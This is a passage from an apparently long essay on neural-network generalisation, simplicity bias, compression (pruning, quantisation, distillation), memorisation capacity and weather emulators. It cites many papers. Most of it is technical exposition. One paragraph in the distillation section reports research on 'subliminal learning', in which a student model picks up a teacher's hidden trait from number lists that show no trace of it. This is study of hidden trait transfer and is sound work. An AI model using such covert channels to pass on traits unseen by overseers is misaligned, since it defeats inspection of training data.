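The formula resembles a theorem that Leonid Levin proved in 1974. If a universal computer runs a program made of random bits, it outputs a string x with probability 2^−K(x), up to a constant factor, where K is now the true Kolmogorov complexity (in a version where no program can be the beginning of another). The random parameters in the experiment correspond to the random program. Levin's proof works only because nobody can compute these probabilities, so it doesn't carry over to networks, and the evidence for them comes from the measurements.

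The experiment measures simplicity by Lempel–Ziv compression, which would rate the centre column of Rule 30 as close to random even though a short program generates it. The experiment therefore shows a bias towards functions whose outputs have visible, repeating patterns, a narrower class than functions with short programs. This supports the reply, because visible patterns are easier to predict than the output of an arbitrary short program. But the experiment used tables with only 128 entries, where looking up an answer always takes little computation.

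### Two exponentials that cancel

Complex functions are exponentially more numerous than simple ones, which works against an exponential preference for simplicity. There are roughly 2^K functions of complexity K, so a function picked uniformly at random is almost always complex. With an ideal compressor, half of all functions have the maximum complexity, a quarter have one bit less, and so on.

Now suppose that each function of complexity K has a probability proportional to 2^−K. The total probability of drawing some function of complexity K is the number of such functions times the probability of each:

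P(K) ∝ 2^K × 2^−K = 1

Functions of complexity 100 outnumber those of complexity 50 by a factor of 2⁵⁰, or about 10¹⁵, but each is less likely by the same factor. The total probability is therefore the same at each level of complexity. Mingard and colleagues measured this total, P(K), for their standard networks and found it nearly flat.

Even a strong preference for simple functions would leave a network producing mostly complex ones if it were slightly weaker than 2^−K. If the preference were 2^−αK with α slightly below 1, P(K) would grow as 2^((1 − α)K). A complexity of 120 would then be about a thousand times more likely than a complexity of 20 for α = 0.9, and about a million times more likely for α = 0.8.

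### Networks in the chaotic regime

Earlier work, including a 2018 paper by Valle-Pérez, Camargo and Louis, had found the exponential bias. It couldn't establish that the bias causes good generalisation, because nobody had a way to reduce the bias without changing the rest of the network. The 2025 paper does this by changing the spread of the random starting weights.

The method depends on the neurons' nonlinear function. These networks use tanh, which squeezes any number into the range from −1 to 1. Let σ be the standard deviation of the starting weights, scaled for the size of the layer. When the bias terms are zero and σ is below 1, each layer brings the signals from two different inputs closer together. When σ is above 1, differences grow from layer to layer. Physicists call this the chaotic regime because small errors grow the same way in a chaotic system. In the limit of infinitely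 wide and deep networks with infinitely large σ, the outputs for any two inputs become unrelated. Each output is then like a separate fair coin toss, so all functions are equally likely and the bias toward simple functions disappears.

The experiment compares σ = 1 with σ = 8, which is well into the chaotic regime but short of that limit. A large bias toward simple functions remains at σ = 8. The researchers estimate that the simplest functions are about 10²⁵ times more likely than the average function, which has a probability of 3 × 10⁻³⁹. Each of the simplest functions therefore has a probability of about 3 × 10⁻¹⁴, or one in 30 trillion draws. Complex functions dominate P(K) because there are so many of them.

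The researchers then trained both kinds of network on 64 of the 128 inputs until they made no mistakes, and tested them on the other 64, repeating this from 1,000 random starting points for each target function. There are 2⁶⁴ ways to fill in the missing 64 outputs, and a learner that picks among them at random with equal probability does no better than chance. On simple targets, the σ = 1 networks made far fewer errors than the σ = 8 networks. The σ = 1 networks tended to find functions simpler than the target, while the σ = 8 networks tended to find more complex ones. Both did badly on very complex targets.

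Another test discarded every solution above a complexity cap. For the learner with no bias, errors grew in proportion to the cap. For the σ = 1 network, raising the cap above the target's complexity made little difference, because the network hardly ever found solutions more complex than the target.

This is good evidence of cause and effect, since the layers and training method stayed the same. The evidence is weaker for realistic tasks. Mingard and colleagues trained networks on 1,000 images of handwritten digits and on 5,000 small colour photographs, and again found more errors as σ or the number of layers grew. But these systems were too large for the full calculation, so the researchers rely on the similarity to the seven-bit case.

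### Is gradient descent the cause?

Networks learn by gradient descent, which repeatedly nudges the weights in the direction that most reduces the error. The usual version, stochastic gradient descent, estimates that direction from a small batch of examples at each step. One explanation of simplicity bias is that this procedure steers the network toward simple functions.

Several findings support the view that neural networks prefer simple functions. Networks tend to learn the slowly varying parts of a function before the rapidly varying ones, an effect called spectral bias. More generally, studies using various measures of complexity have found that networks learn simpler functions before more complex ones. In linear models, when many choices of weights fit the data exactly, gradient descent from a suitable start provably converges to the one with the smallest sum of squared weights.

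But none of this shows that gradient descent is needed. If simple functions take up most of the space of possible weights, then almost any search will find them, and will probably find them early. To test this, one can ask what would happen without gradient descent. Draw random parameters, throw away every network that makes a mistake on the training data S, and look at the functions that are left. By Bayes' theorem, their probabilities are:

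P(f|S) = P(f)/P(S) for functions that fit S, and 0 for all others

Here P(S) is the chance that a random network fits the training data. The functions that fit have the same relative probabilities as they did in the untrained network.

For the seven-bit networks, Mingard and colleagues combined the measured P(K) with a factor for how likely functions of each complexity are to fit the training data. A function that is wrong on a fraction ε of all inputs agrees with m random examples with a probability of about (1 − ε)^m, or about one in 850 for ε = 10% and m = 64. The combined prediction used no information about gradient descent, yet it closely matched the complexity of the functions that gradient descent found, both for σ = 1 and for σ = 8.

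In an earlier study from the same group, Mingard and colleagues made the comparison on handwritten digits, pictures of clothing and film reviews, using several types of network. They report that gradient descent chose functions with roughly the probabilities that random drawing would give. They approximated those probabilities using infinitely wide networks, since waiting for a random network to fit the data would take far too long. Methods derived from infinitely wide networks also generalise nearly as well as ordinary networks, without using gradient descent. Chiang and colleagues likewise argued in *Loss landscapes are all you need* (2023) that one can explain generalisation without a special bias in gradient descent.

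The random-label experiment supports the same conclusion. If gradient descent could find only simple functions, it could not have fitted random labels so easily. Gradient descent also failed to make up for the missing bias toward simple functions in the chaotic regime.

The architecture therefore seems to be the main factor in whether a network generalises at all, but not every architecture necessarily favours simplicity. Networks built from rectified linear units kept their simplicity bias at every σ tested, while those with tanh lost much of it. Teney and colleagues concluded in *Neural Redshift* (2024) that the bias depends on components such as the activation function and isn't inherent in neural networks. Training still affects how well a network performs. In one study, small batches improved accuracy by up to five percentage points over large ones. Gradient descent also allows networks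 of finite width to learn new features of the data, which the infinitely wide approximations can't do.

### Larger networks and transformers

The evidence for simplicity bias is thinner for transformers, the architecture that modern language models use. In 2022 Bhattamishra and colleagues studied small transformers on Boolean functions and measured sensitivity, which is how readily the output changes when one input bit flips. As with other networks, transformers with random weights computed functions that were much less sensitive than functions chosen uniformly at random.

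Nobody can write out everything a large network does as a string, so larger models need another measure of simplicity. Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying and Optimizing Simplicity via Polynomial Representations*, say that the field still lacks one that applies broadly, and they propose the "effective degree". They move in a straight line between two data points and record how the network's output changes. They then approximate the resulting curve by a sum of standard polynomials of degree 0, 1, 2 and so on. The normalised effective degree is the average of these degrees, weighted by the size of each polynomial's coefficient. If a first-degree and a third-degree polynomial contribute equally to the curve, the result is 2. Averaging over many pairs of points gives a score for the network.

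Simplicity here means low order, as in the argument from physics, but measured on trained networks. Across 27 training set-ups for an image classifier, a higher effective degree went with a larger gap between accuracy on training images and on new ones. The same was true of fine-tuned versions of CLIP, a transformer-based model that learned from images and their captions. Another popular measure is how sharply the error rises when the weights are disturbed, but for CLIP a sharper rise went with a smaller gap, the opposite of what was expected. These correlations can't establish cause, but Zhang and colleagues also penalised high effective degree during training, which improved generalisation in image and text classification.

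None of these experiments tested a large language model such as GPT-4. Mingard and colleagues suspect that much of the recent progress in such models comes from biases that training adds on top of simplicity bias. If so, the seven-bit results are a poor guide to the details of what these models have learned.

### Does simplicity explain success?

Sterkenburg and colleagues accept that networks may favour functions that researchers call simple, but they object to the claim that networks generalise well because those functions are simple.

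Classical learning theory does contain theorems about simplicity, but they concern whole collections of functions. Suppose a learner chooses from a fixed collection of H functions and finds one that fits m examples exactly. With a probability of at least 1 − δ, its error on new data is at most:

(ln H + ln(1/δ))/m

For a collection of 1,000 functions, 100 examples and δ = 5%, the limit is about 10%. It's the same whether the functions are simple or random tables, because only their number appears in the formula. Sterkenburg and colleagues know of no theorem that derives such a limit from the simplicity of a single function. They think the name "Occam's razor" makes an assumption about the world look like an established principle.

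Some newer bounds partly answer this by weighting functions by their probability instead of counting them. Mingard and colleagues use one that limits a network's error to about −ln P(S)/m, where P(S) is the probability that a random network fits the training set S and m is the number of training examples. If one random network in a million fits 64 examples, the limit is about 22%. For a learner with no bias, P(S) is 2^−m and the limit is about 69%, which is worse than the 50% error from guessing between two labels.

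Sterkenburg and colleagues reply that such bounds are useful only when the data suit the network's built-in preferences, and that fit is what needs explaining. This seems right, because the "no free lunch" theorems show that no learner beats chance when averaged over every possible target function. A network that does better than chance on simple targets must therefore do worse than chance on others.

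The missing premise is that real data are simple in the way networks favour, and there is some evidence for this. By one estimate, images of handwritten digits with 784 pixels each vary in only about 15 effective dimensions, and colour photographs in a standard set, with 3,072 values each, vary in about 35. Sterkenburg and colleagues doubt that "the world is simple" is a good enough explanation, and suggest that people may create some of the simplicity when they collect and label data. They concede that this explanation fits text from the internet less well, since nobody arranged most of it for machines to learn.

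This criticism does little to weaken the second step of the reply. It is only about whether learning simple functions explains networks' accuracy, and it leaves open whether they learn such functions. For someone predicting what a network will do, which function it learns matters more than why that function works.

### Simple in which language?

Complexity depends on the language of description. Kolmogorov complexity limits this dependence, because changing from one universal computer to another alters it by at most a constant that doesn't depend on the object. But for strings of 128 bits, the constant can be larger than the string. The number of parameters is also an unreliable measure of complexity. Sterkenburg and colleagues point to the curves sin(αx), which have a single parameter but can separate arbitrarily many suitably placed points in every possible way.

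The measurements have some support, because several measures of complexity agree for Boolean functions. Lempel–Ziv complexity correlates well with the length of a logical expression for the function, its sensitivity, and how densely the boundaries between its outputs are packed. Mingard and colleagues say they know of no such comparison for popular image datasets.

Although measures of simplicity can agree, a function that is short to describe and easy to compute isn't always simple for a neural network. Parity, for example, outputs 1 when an odd number of its inputs are 1. It can be described in one sentence and computed with a few additions modulo 2, the operation that gave Rule 90 its shortcut. Yet in one of the seven-bit tests, networks trained on parity did worse than chance on new inputs.

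In 1964, Ray Solomonoff proposed a prior intended to favour simplicity in a way that suits every learnable problem. It is based on the probabilities in Levin's theorem, and several authors now use it to interpret deep learning. *Solomonoff Induction* (Sterkenburg, 2026) explains why no computable method can be universal, using an argument that goes back to the philosopher Hilary Putnam. For any program that predicts the next bit of a sequence, we can build a sequence by running the program at each step and writing down whichever bit it rates less likely. The program never learns this sequence, although another program could generate it exactly.

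The argument applies to a neural network together with its training procedure. The code for both may be short, so the sequence they fail to predict also has a short description. Producing that sequence takes a lot of computation, because each new bit requires running the learner again. Networks therefore can't favour every function that has a short program. They fail to learn some functions whose programs are short but slow, as the programs for irreducible processes are.

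### When more data favour complexity

Simplicity bias can also lead a network to the wrong function. Photographs of water birds usually have water in the background, and a network trained to tell water birds from land birds may learn to rely on the water, because it is easier to detect than the shape of a bird. The network then misclassifies a duck in a field. In 2020 Shah and colleagues argued that networks are so biased towards simplicity that they miss subtler features of the data. Mingard and colleagues treat this problem as secondary because they are asking why networks generalise at all, but it is central for anyone who has to rely on a network outside its training conditions.

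Marty, Elmoznino and colleagues (2026), in *A Compression Perspective on Simplicity Bias*, try to predict which feature a network will use. They imagine sending someone the labels of N training examples in as few bits as possible. The sender first transmits a model, which takes L bits, and then corrects the model's predictions, which takes an extra D bits per example on average. The best model is the one with the lowest total:

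L + N × D

The first term is fixed and the second grows with the amount of data. A more complex model (L₂, D₂) therefore overtakes a simpler but less accurate one (L₁, D₁) when N exceeds (L₂ − L₁)/(D₁ − D₂). The seven-bit results have the same form, since the negative logarithm of 2^−K × (1 − ε)^m is K plus a penalty proportional to m.

To illustrate with invented numbers, suppose a model that uses the background takes 100 bits to describe and needs 0.2 extra bits per photograph. A model that uses the bird takes 1,000 bits and needs 0.05 extra bits per photograph. A third model, which also learns the peculiarities of each place where the photographs were taken, takes 10,000 bits and needs no extra bits. The background model has the smallest total up to 6,000 photographs, the bird model from there to 180,000, and the third model after that. As the data increase, the network therefore becomes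 more reliable at first, then less reliable once it switches to the third model, which may fail on photographs from new places.

Marty and colleagues tested this by training networks to tell whether a handwritten digit was smaller or larger than five. They gave the digits colours that partly matched the answer and, in some tests, added small watermarks that gave more information but took many examples to learn. As the data grew, the networks switched from relying on colour to relying on shape and then, where there were watermarks, to relying on those. The predicted and observed switching points had a correlation of 0.976 across the set-ups, although the networks switched gradually rather than all at once.

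The agreement is less surprising than it looks in the figure, because part of it follows from how the researchers estimated L. They trained networks on one feature at a time and added up the extra errors each network made before it learned the feature, so "simple" here means "quickly learned by this kind of network". Marty and colleagues also acknowledge that their candidate models use completely separate features, which is rarely true of real tasks.

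Still, the trade-off doesn't depend on those details, and it limits how much simplicity bias supports the reply. A model that takes an extra million bits to describe has to save one bit per example to make up for them on a million examples, but only a thousandth of a bit per example on a billion. A larger training set can therefore justify a more complex model, provided that the data contain complex patterns to learn.

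## What does it show that networks can be pruned and distilled?

The third step of the reply to Wolfram is that trained networks can be compressed with little loss of performance. If so, the function a network computes must be simpler than the number of its weights suggests. How much simpler depends on the compression method and on whether we compare average scores or individual answers.

### Removing weights

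Pruning removes weights, neurons or layers from a trained network. In the usual recipe, engineers train the network, set the weights closest to zero to exactly zero, and train the remaining weights a little longer to repair the damage. They can repeat the last two steps until accuracy falls. (Some researchers instead train networks to have few connections from the outset, mainly to make them easier to read.)

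In *The Lottery Ticket Hypothesis*, Frankle and Carbin (2018) changed one step. After each round of pruning, they reset the surviving weights to their random values from before training, then trained the smaller network. One of their networks, a classifier of handwritten digits with 266,000 weights, learned fastest with about 21% of its weights left. It still matched the original with 3.6% left, fewer than 10,000 weights. When they gave the surviving connections new random starting values instead, accuracy began to drop once about 21% of the weights were left. They concluded that a large random network contains small subnetworks that happen to start with suitable values, which they called winning tickets. If so, much of a network's size helps training find a solution but isn't needed to express it.

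Retraining a large language model many times takes too much compute, so *SparseGPT* (2023) prunes in a single pass. It runs sample text through the model and records each layer's inputs. As it deletes weights, it adjusts the others to change the layer's outputs as little as possible. For example, suppose a neuron adds 3 times one input to 1 times another, and the two inputs are almost always equal. If the method deletes the smaller weight, it can keep the output nearly the same by raising the other weight to about 4. On two models with roughly 175 billion weights each, it removed 50–60% of the weights with a minor loss of accuracy. When the smallest weights were deleted without adjusting the rest, the accuracy of such models collapsed once more than 30% of the weights were gone.

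Whole layers can also be removed. *The Unreasonable Ineffectiveness of the Deeper Layers* (2024) removes a block of consecutive layers whose output points in nearly the same direction as its input, then repairs the model with a small amount of further training. The largest models could lose up to about half their layers before their scores on question-answering tests collapsed. The paper suggests that the early layers store knowledge, while the deeper ones matter more for tasks such as mathematical reasoning. Of these methods, only removing layers reduces a network's serial depth, the number of steps it has to carry out one after another, and here the reduction is at most about a factor of two.

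*Hidden in Plain Sight* (2026) tries to go much further, removing 95% of the weights of LLaMA-2-7B, Meta's 7-billion-parameter language model from 2023. The paper measures the damage by perplexity, which is roughly the number of equally likely words the model is choosing between at each point in a text. The intact model's perplexity is between 5 and 5.5.

| Method, at 95% of weights removed | Text used for training (tokens) | Hours | Perplexity |
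|---|---|---|---|
| SparseGPT in one pass | none | 0.25 | 5,619 |
| ELSA | 67 million | 1.87 | 38.91 |
| BEST | 67 million | 1.74 | 24.34 |
| SparseGPT with further training | 524 million | 10.4 | 18.75 |
| BEST | 524 million | 10.3 | 13.48 |

BEST removes weights gradually while training continues. This rescues a model that pruning in one step destroys, but the rescued model is still far worse than the original. *Prune Gradually, Adapt Sparsely* (2026) cites an earlier comparison, on vision models and a small language model, in which pruning in one step worked better at low levels of pruning and pruning in repeated steps worked better at high levels. With a fixed amount of retraining, the two methods were equal at about 80% pruning.

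The percentages also overstate the saving. A pruned network's file has to record which weights remain, and if 5% remain in no particular pattern, that takes about 0.29 bits for every original weight. For a network of 7 billion weights, the positions take about 250 megabytes and the remaining weights take 700 megabytes at 16 bits each. The file therefore shrinks from 14 gigabytes to a little under one, a factor of about 15 instead of the 20 that the 5% figure suggests.

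### Fewer bits per weight

Quantisation keeps every weight but stores it less precisely. With b bits, a weight can take only 2ᵇ values, so it is rounded to the nearest one. For weights between −1 and 1, 8 bits give 256 values about 0.008 apart, 4 bits give 16 values about 0.13 apart, and 2 bits give four values about 0.67 apart. Engineers usually give each group of about 128 weights its own scale, and the better methods choose the rounding that changes a layer's outputs least on sample text. A model with 8 billion parameters takes up 16 gigabytes at 16 bits per weight and about 4 gigabytes at 4 bits.

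Kumar, Ankner and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Laws for Precision*, trained 465 language models to find out what this costs. They fitted the increase in a finished model's prediction error, δ, to a formula of this form:

δ = C × (Dᵃ/Nᵇ) × e^(−P/c)

Here D is the number of training tokens, N the number of parameters and P the number of bits per weight after quantisation, while C, a, b and c are positive constants. Each bit removed multiplies the damage by the same factor. Since a and b are similar, the damage depends mainly on the number of tokens per parameter, and it is greater for models trained on more data. Past a certain point, extra training data improved the full model but made its quantised version worse. Kumar and colleagues suggest that training on more data packs more information into the weights, so rounding destroys more of it. This fits the trade-off in which a larger training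 set can justify a more complex model.

Engineers can also train a model in low precision from the start. Kumar and colleagues find that this acts like a loss of parameters, so that a model with N parameters and P-bit weights performs as if it had N(1 − e^(−P/γ)) parameters. Taking γ = 2 for illustration, a model performs as if it had 98% of its parameters with 8-bit weights, 86% with 4-bit weights, and 63% with 2-bit weights. *1-Bit Wonder* (2026) uses a similar levelling-off curve for models trained with very few bits per weight.

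The claim about data is in dispute. Kumar and colleagues tested models of up to 1.7 billion parameters on up to 26 billion tokens. Catalan-Tatjer, Ajroldi and Geiping examined hundreds of saved stages from the training of open models with up to 32 billion parameters and 15 trillion training tokens in *Training Dynamics Impact Post-Training Quantization Robustness* (2025). In one of these models, the damage from quantisation stayed roughly level for some ten trillion tokens, then rose sharply when the developers lowered the learning rate (the size of each adjustment to the weights) at the end of training. To separate the effect of the learning rate from that of the amount of data, the researchers trained a small model on between 10 billion and 100 billion tokens, lowering the learning rate at the end of each run. The damage was about the same for every amount of data.

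This is the stronger evidence, because it covers larger models and varies one factor at a time. Developers lower the learning rate because doing so improves the model, so limiting the damage from quantisation can mean giving up some of that improvement. But Catalan-Tatjer and colleagues also found that higher learning rates, or averaging the weights of several training runs, reduced the damage, in some cases with no loss of quality. So how well a network compresses depends on how its developers trained it as well as on what it learned.

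### The same score from different answers

Most of these results are averages. *Accuracy is Not All You Need* (Dutta, Kwatra and colleagues, 2024) compared individual answers before and after compression and counted "flips", answers that changed from right to wrong or wrong to right. Across six ways of quantising a model and seven tests, accuracy stayed within 2% of the original, but up to 13.6% of answers flipped. Only one method, which kept 8 bits per weight and left the rest of the calculation at 16 bits, produced almost no flips.

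The errors cancel so closely because small disturbances change wrong answers more often than right ones. This offsets another difference: on a question with four options, any change to a right answer makes it wrong, but only one in three possible changes to a wrong answer would correct it. Wrong answers change more often because they tend to have a smaller margin, the gap in probability between a model's first and second choices. For Llama-2-70B, a larger relative of the model above, the average margin on a large set of exam questions was 0.76 when it answered correctly and 0.43 when it didn't. In 4-bit form, the model changed 5.0% of its right answers and 13.2% of its wrong ones.

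Suppose such a model starts with 600 right answers out of 1,000. It then gets 30 of those wrong and changes 53 of its 400 wrong answers. If half of those 53 changes are to the correct option, it gains about 26 right answers. Its score falls from 60% to 59.6%, while 56 answers have switched between right and wrong.

When Dutta and colleagues pruned weights or dropped layers, flips again rose steadily from the first cuts, while accuracy barely moved. On multi-step school mathematics problems, 12–30% of answers flipped, compared with 2–4% on easy trivia questions. Compressed models with many flips also did worse in open-ended conversation.

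Some flips would happen without any compression. *Sirius-Tiamat* (2026) describes a study that counts only the flips beyond those caused by restarting the software, changing the engine that runs the model, or processing questions in different batches. It also reports Almeida Felicio's finding that, for 19 language models, the rate of flips was close to the average probability that compression shifts from one answer to another. If that holds up, flips are an ordinary result of small shifts in probability when answers are nearly tied. A user who has tested the original can still expect a similar score from the compressed version, but can't assume it will give the same answer to a particular question.

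Pruning also affects some inputs much more than others. In 2019 Hooker and colleagues pruned image classifiers and found that overall accuracy hardly changed, while accuracy fell sharply on a small set of images, many of them unusual. Average accuracy barely reflects these losses because the affected images are rare, but such cases matter most to someone worried about what a system will do in unfamiliar conditions.

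### How much a parameter holds

Pruning and distillation can't make a network that has memorised random facts smaller than the information in those facts without losing some of them. Two groups have tried to measure how many facts a network can hold.

Allen-Zhu and Li (2024), in *Physics of Language Models*, trained language models on biographies of invented people with random birth dates, employers and other attributes. Because the attributes are random, one can calculate from a model's accuracy how many bits it must have stored. Models of many sizes levelled off at about 2 bits per parameter when each fact appeared about 1,000 times in training. With 100 appearances, the figure was about 1 bit, so models store rarely seen facts less efficiently. Quantising the weights to 8 bits did not reduce capacity, but quantising them to 4 bits reduced it from about 2 to 0.7 bits per parameter. This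 loss is much larger than test scores at 4 bits would suggest, probably because these models were storing as much as they could, and the tests require far less than a model can hold.

*How much do language models memorize?* (Morris, Sitawarin et al., 2025) trained small transformers on meaningless strings of random tokens. The information content of such a string is known exactly, so subtracting the number of bits needed to encode it using the model's predictions gives the amount the model has memorised. The total memorised rose with the amount of training data until it levelled off at about 3.6 bits per parameter. Doubling the precision of the weights from 16 to 32 bits raised this limit only from 3.51 to 3.83 bits per parameter, so most of the extra bits stored nothing.

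At 3.6 bits each, 8 billion parameters hold 28.8 billion bits, or 3.6 gigabytes. If such a model were full of random data, those 3.6 gigabytes could not be compressed any further. At 16 bits per weight, the model's file would take up 16 gigabytes, so more than three-quarters of it would be redundant. This agrees fairly well with experience, since quantising weights to about 4 bits does little harm, but going lower does a good deal of harm.

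Morris and colleagues measured capacity on models of at most 20 million parameters, so applying their result to a model with 8 billion is a long extrapolation. A model trained on ordinary text also isn't full of random data. When the researchers trained a model on more real text than it had capacity for, it memorised less about individual passages and learned more of the patterns they shared. So 3.6 gigabytes is the most that such a model can have memorised, and the incompressible part may be smaller.

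Li (2026), in *Incompressible Knowledge Probes*, tries to separate the two parts in working models. Models have needed fewer and fewer parameters for skills such as reasoning and following instructions. By one estimate, the capability of a model with a given number of parameters doubles every three and a half months. Li argues that obscure facts can't follow this trend. A club's founding year takes 9 bits to store if all one knows is that it falls within a range of 500 years, however good the network's design.

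Li tested open models of different ages on about 1,300 factual questions. For a given size, accuracy rose by only 0.13 percentage points a month, which is statistically indistinguishable from zero, whereas the general trend would have implied 1.29 points. This is a preprint by one author at a company, and Li chose questions that can't be worked out by reasoning. But the contrast is large, and it matches what the experiments on random data suggest.

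### Training a copy

In distillation, a "student" network learns from the outputs of a "teacher". The teacher can be a larger network or another kind of system, such as the search-based chess engine from which one network learned chess. In the standard method, the teacher assigns a probability to every possible answer. Engineers soften these probabilities by dividing the scores they are computed from by a number called the temperature, then train the student to reproduce the softened probabilities.

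Suppose a teacher network, shown an image of a cat, gives "cat", "fox" and "lorry" scores of 5, 3 and 0. At temperature 1, the softmax turns these into 88%, 12% and 0.6%. At temperature 4, they become 53%, 32% and 15%, so the student learns more from the less likely answers, such as that this cat looks more like a fox than a lorry.

*Distillation Scaling Laws* (2025) gives a formula for the prediction error of a distilled language model. The student's error is the teacher's error plus a term that depends on the student's size, the amount of data and the teacher's strength. This term vanishes with unlimited size and data. A better teacher helps a real student only up to a point, after which the gap between them is so wide that the student gets worse.

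Distillation has been very effective for models that write out their reasoning before they answer. In January 2025 DeepSeek released R1, a reasoning model with 671 billion parameters. It also released smaller models trained on about 800,000 examples, most of them written by R1. On a mathematics competition for strong school pupils, R1 solved 79.8% of the problems and a distilled model with 32 billion parameters solved 72.6%. When DeepSeek instead trained the same smaller model by the kind of trial and error that had produced R1, the model solved 47%. The distilled models need less computation for each word because their networks are smaller, but they still write out long chains of reasoning.

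A student can also do well without being a faithful copy. *Does Knowledge Distillation Really Work?* (Stanton, Izmailov and colleagues, 2021) measured how often a student's top answer matched its teacher's. When a small network classified handwritten digits, the two agreed on more than 99% of new images. On harder images in 100 categories, the highest agreement was 86%, with a teacher made of five networks. Students trained to imitate a different teacher often agreed with this teacher nearly as well, which suggests that much of the agreement comes from both being right.

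Agreement stayed low even when student and teacher had exactly the same design, so the student's size doesn't explain the gap. A perfect copy was possible in that case, because the student could have had the teacher's own weights, but training didn't find one. In one test, the student agreed with its teacher on 79% of the images used for distillation, and training more than 16 times as long raised this only to 83%. When Stanton and colleagues started the student about three-eighths of the way from random weights to the teacher's weights, agreement jumped to nearly 100%, so the obstacle was finding the right weights.

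*Revisiting Knowledge Distillation* (2025) again found that agreement between student and teacher fell short of 100% in every setting tested. *On the Generalization vs Fidelity Paradox in Knowledge Distillation* (2025) found that distillation improved student language models, but that their performance had little to do with how closely they agreed with the teacher. A student's success is therefore weak evidence that it works the same way as its teacher, and studying the student may mislead us about what the teacher would do.

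Students can also acquire traits that nobody can see in their training data, an effect that Cloud and colleagues named subliminal learning in 2025. They told a language model that it loved cats and asked it to continue lists of three-digit numbers. They discarded every reply that contained anything except numbers, and trained another copy of the same model on the rest. This student became more likely to say "cat" when asked for its favourite animal.

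*Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (Nief, Fu and colleagues, 2026) shows that the effect is fragile. LoRA is a method of further training that takes relatively little compute. It leaves a network's weights alone and trains a small correction to them, whose size depends on a setting called the rank. In open models, the effect was strongest at middling ranks and disappeared when the researchers trained all the weights. It also depended on the system prompt, the standing instruction at the start of a conversation. In one experiment, the share of answers naming a wolf rose from 8.9% to 50.4% with the system prompt used in training, and was only 12.9% with no system prompt.

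So subliminal learning may not be a reliable way for traits to spread. But calling it an artefact of LoRA goes a little far, because Cloud and colleagues saw it most reliably in OpenAI's models, and OpenAI doesn't disclose how its service trains them. The fragility doesn't offer much reassurance about prediction, because reading all the numbers would have revealed no reference to wolves, and testing the student without its system prompt would have shown almost nothing unusual.

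### From compression to guarantees

Compression does support one kind of prediction with mathematical force. Recall that a learner choosing among H functions has a limit on its error that depends on ln H. If a network fits into a file of C bits, under a compression scheme fixed before anyone saw the data, it is one of at most 2^C networks, so ln H is C ln 2. For a network that makes some mistakes in training, the corresponding theorem says that, with a probability of at least 1 − δ, its error rate on new data exceeds its error rate on m training examples by at most:

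√[(C ln 2 + ln(1/δ)) / 2m]

A model with 8 billion parameters at 2 bits each has a C of 16 billion. If it is trained on 15 trillion tokens of text in documents of 1,000 tokens, and each document counts as one example, the limit is about 0.61, which is nearly useless for an error rate between 0 and 1. Counting each token as an example would lower the limit to 0.02, but the theorem requires independent examples, and neighbouring words are far from independent.

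Lotfi and colleagues obtained the first informative limits of this kind for language models in 2023, by training the models in a highly compressible form. They found that larger models were more compressible and had better guarantees. In 2024 they proved a version that counts tokens and applied it to models with up to 70 billion parameters. It limits the average error in predicting a fresh next token after passages like those in the training text. The guarantee applies to the compressed model, whose answers may differ from the original's. It doesn't identify which predictions will be wrong, and it doesn't cover other kinds of text.

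Singular learning theory can be used to study why networks compress so well. The mathematician Sumio Watanabe developed it for models in which many parameter settings give the same function. The theory measures what share of the settings near a solution have an error within ε of the lowest possible. For small ε, this share shrinks roughly as ε^λ, where λ is called the learning coefficient, so describing one such setting takes about λ log₂(1/ε) bits. In a textbook statistical model, λ is half the number of parameters, but it can be much smaller in a neural network.

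Two weights are enough to show the difference. Let each lie between −1 and 1, and let ε, the largest acceptable error, be 0.0001. If the error is w₁² + w₂², the good settings form a small disc around zero that takes up 0.008% of the square, and locating it takes about 14 bits. If the weights act one after the other, so that the error is (w₁w₂)², the good settings form a cross along both axes that takes up 5.6% of the square, and locating it takes about 4 bits. In this second case, when one weight is near zero, the other has little effect on the error, so it can be rounded very roughly or removed.

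In 2025 Urdshals and colleagues tested this connection on Pythia, a family of open language models. They estimated each model's learning coefficient and compared it with how far they could quantise or otherwise compress the model before its error rose. The two were closely related, in some cases linearly. This gives compressibility a better theoretical footing than counting weights does. But the learning coefficient measures how precisely one must specify the weights, not how much computation it takes to find out what the network will do.

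### Is a smaller network easier to predict?

A network that runs Rule 30 shows how much these two things can differ. Its neurons output 1 when the sum of their weighted inputs reaches a threshold, and 0 otherwise. The first neuron's output, a, is 1 when the cell or its right neighbour is black. The second outputs 1 when p + a is at least 1, where p is the left neighbour's value, and the third outputs 1 when p + a is 2. Subtracting the third output from the second gives the cell's new value. Every weight is 1 or −1, and the same few neurons are used for every cell at every step.

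If the network running Rule 30 also had a billion neurons with tiny random weights that never affected the output, pruning would remove all of them without changing any answer. Quantisation would reduce the remaining weights to one bit each without loss, and the whole network would fit in a file of a few hundred bytes. This would be a great success by every measure in this part of the debate, but the compressed network would still be computing Rule 30, for which nobody has found a shortcut.

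Trained networks may well be easier to predict than Rule 30, but the fact that they can be compressed doesn't show this. The studies of pruning, quantisation and distillation measure file size, speed and accuracy, not whether a compressed network's behaviour is easier to forecast than the original's. A student ten times smaller than its teacher can estimate the teacher's output with less computation, but the saving is only a constant factor, and the estimate is often wrong in exactly the cases where the answer was in doubt.

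Li's division between skills and facts makes the inference weaker still. The facts a network has memorised are hard to compress, but its outputs about them are easy to predict in principle, because they can be looked up, as with a stored list of coin tosses. The skills are procedures, and they are the part that shrinks from year to year, but a short procedure that has to run for many steps is what Wolfram has in mind.

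## Can trained networks skip calculations that used to be run step by step?

An emulator is a trained network that predicts the result of a simulation or search without running it. A working emulator is more direct evidence of a shortcut than any reduction in file size, because we can compare the computation it uses with the computation it replaces. The best-known examples are in weather forecasting, protein structure and chess.

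### Weather: thousands of steps in one

A conventional weather forecasting program, or solver, divides the atmosphere into cells. It uses the equations of fluid motion to calculate how the wind, temperature and moisture in each cell change over the next few seconds, then repeats the calculation from the result. The steps have to be short, because the calculation becomes unstable if a wave crosses more than about one cell in a step. ICON, a solver from the German Weather Service and the Max Planck Institute for Meteorology, tracks sound waves, which travel about 12 kilometres in 36 seconds. It takes 36-second steps with cells 20 kilometres wide, and 4.5-second steps with cells 2.5 kilometres wide.

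Emulators learn much longer steps from records of past weather. Pangu-Weather, released in 2023, consists of four networks that predict the atmosphere 1, 3, 6 and 24 hours ahead. It represents the atmosphere with about 72 million numbers, which give five quantities at each of 13 heights and four at the surface for every point on a quarter-degree grid. One pass through the 24-hour network turns today's numbers into tomorrow's. To forecast 71 hours ahead, Pangu takes eight steps: two of 24 hours, three of 6 hours, one of 3 hours and two of 1 hour. ICON takes 7,100 steps to cover the same period on its 20-kilometre grid.

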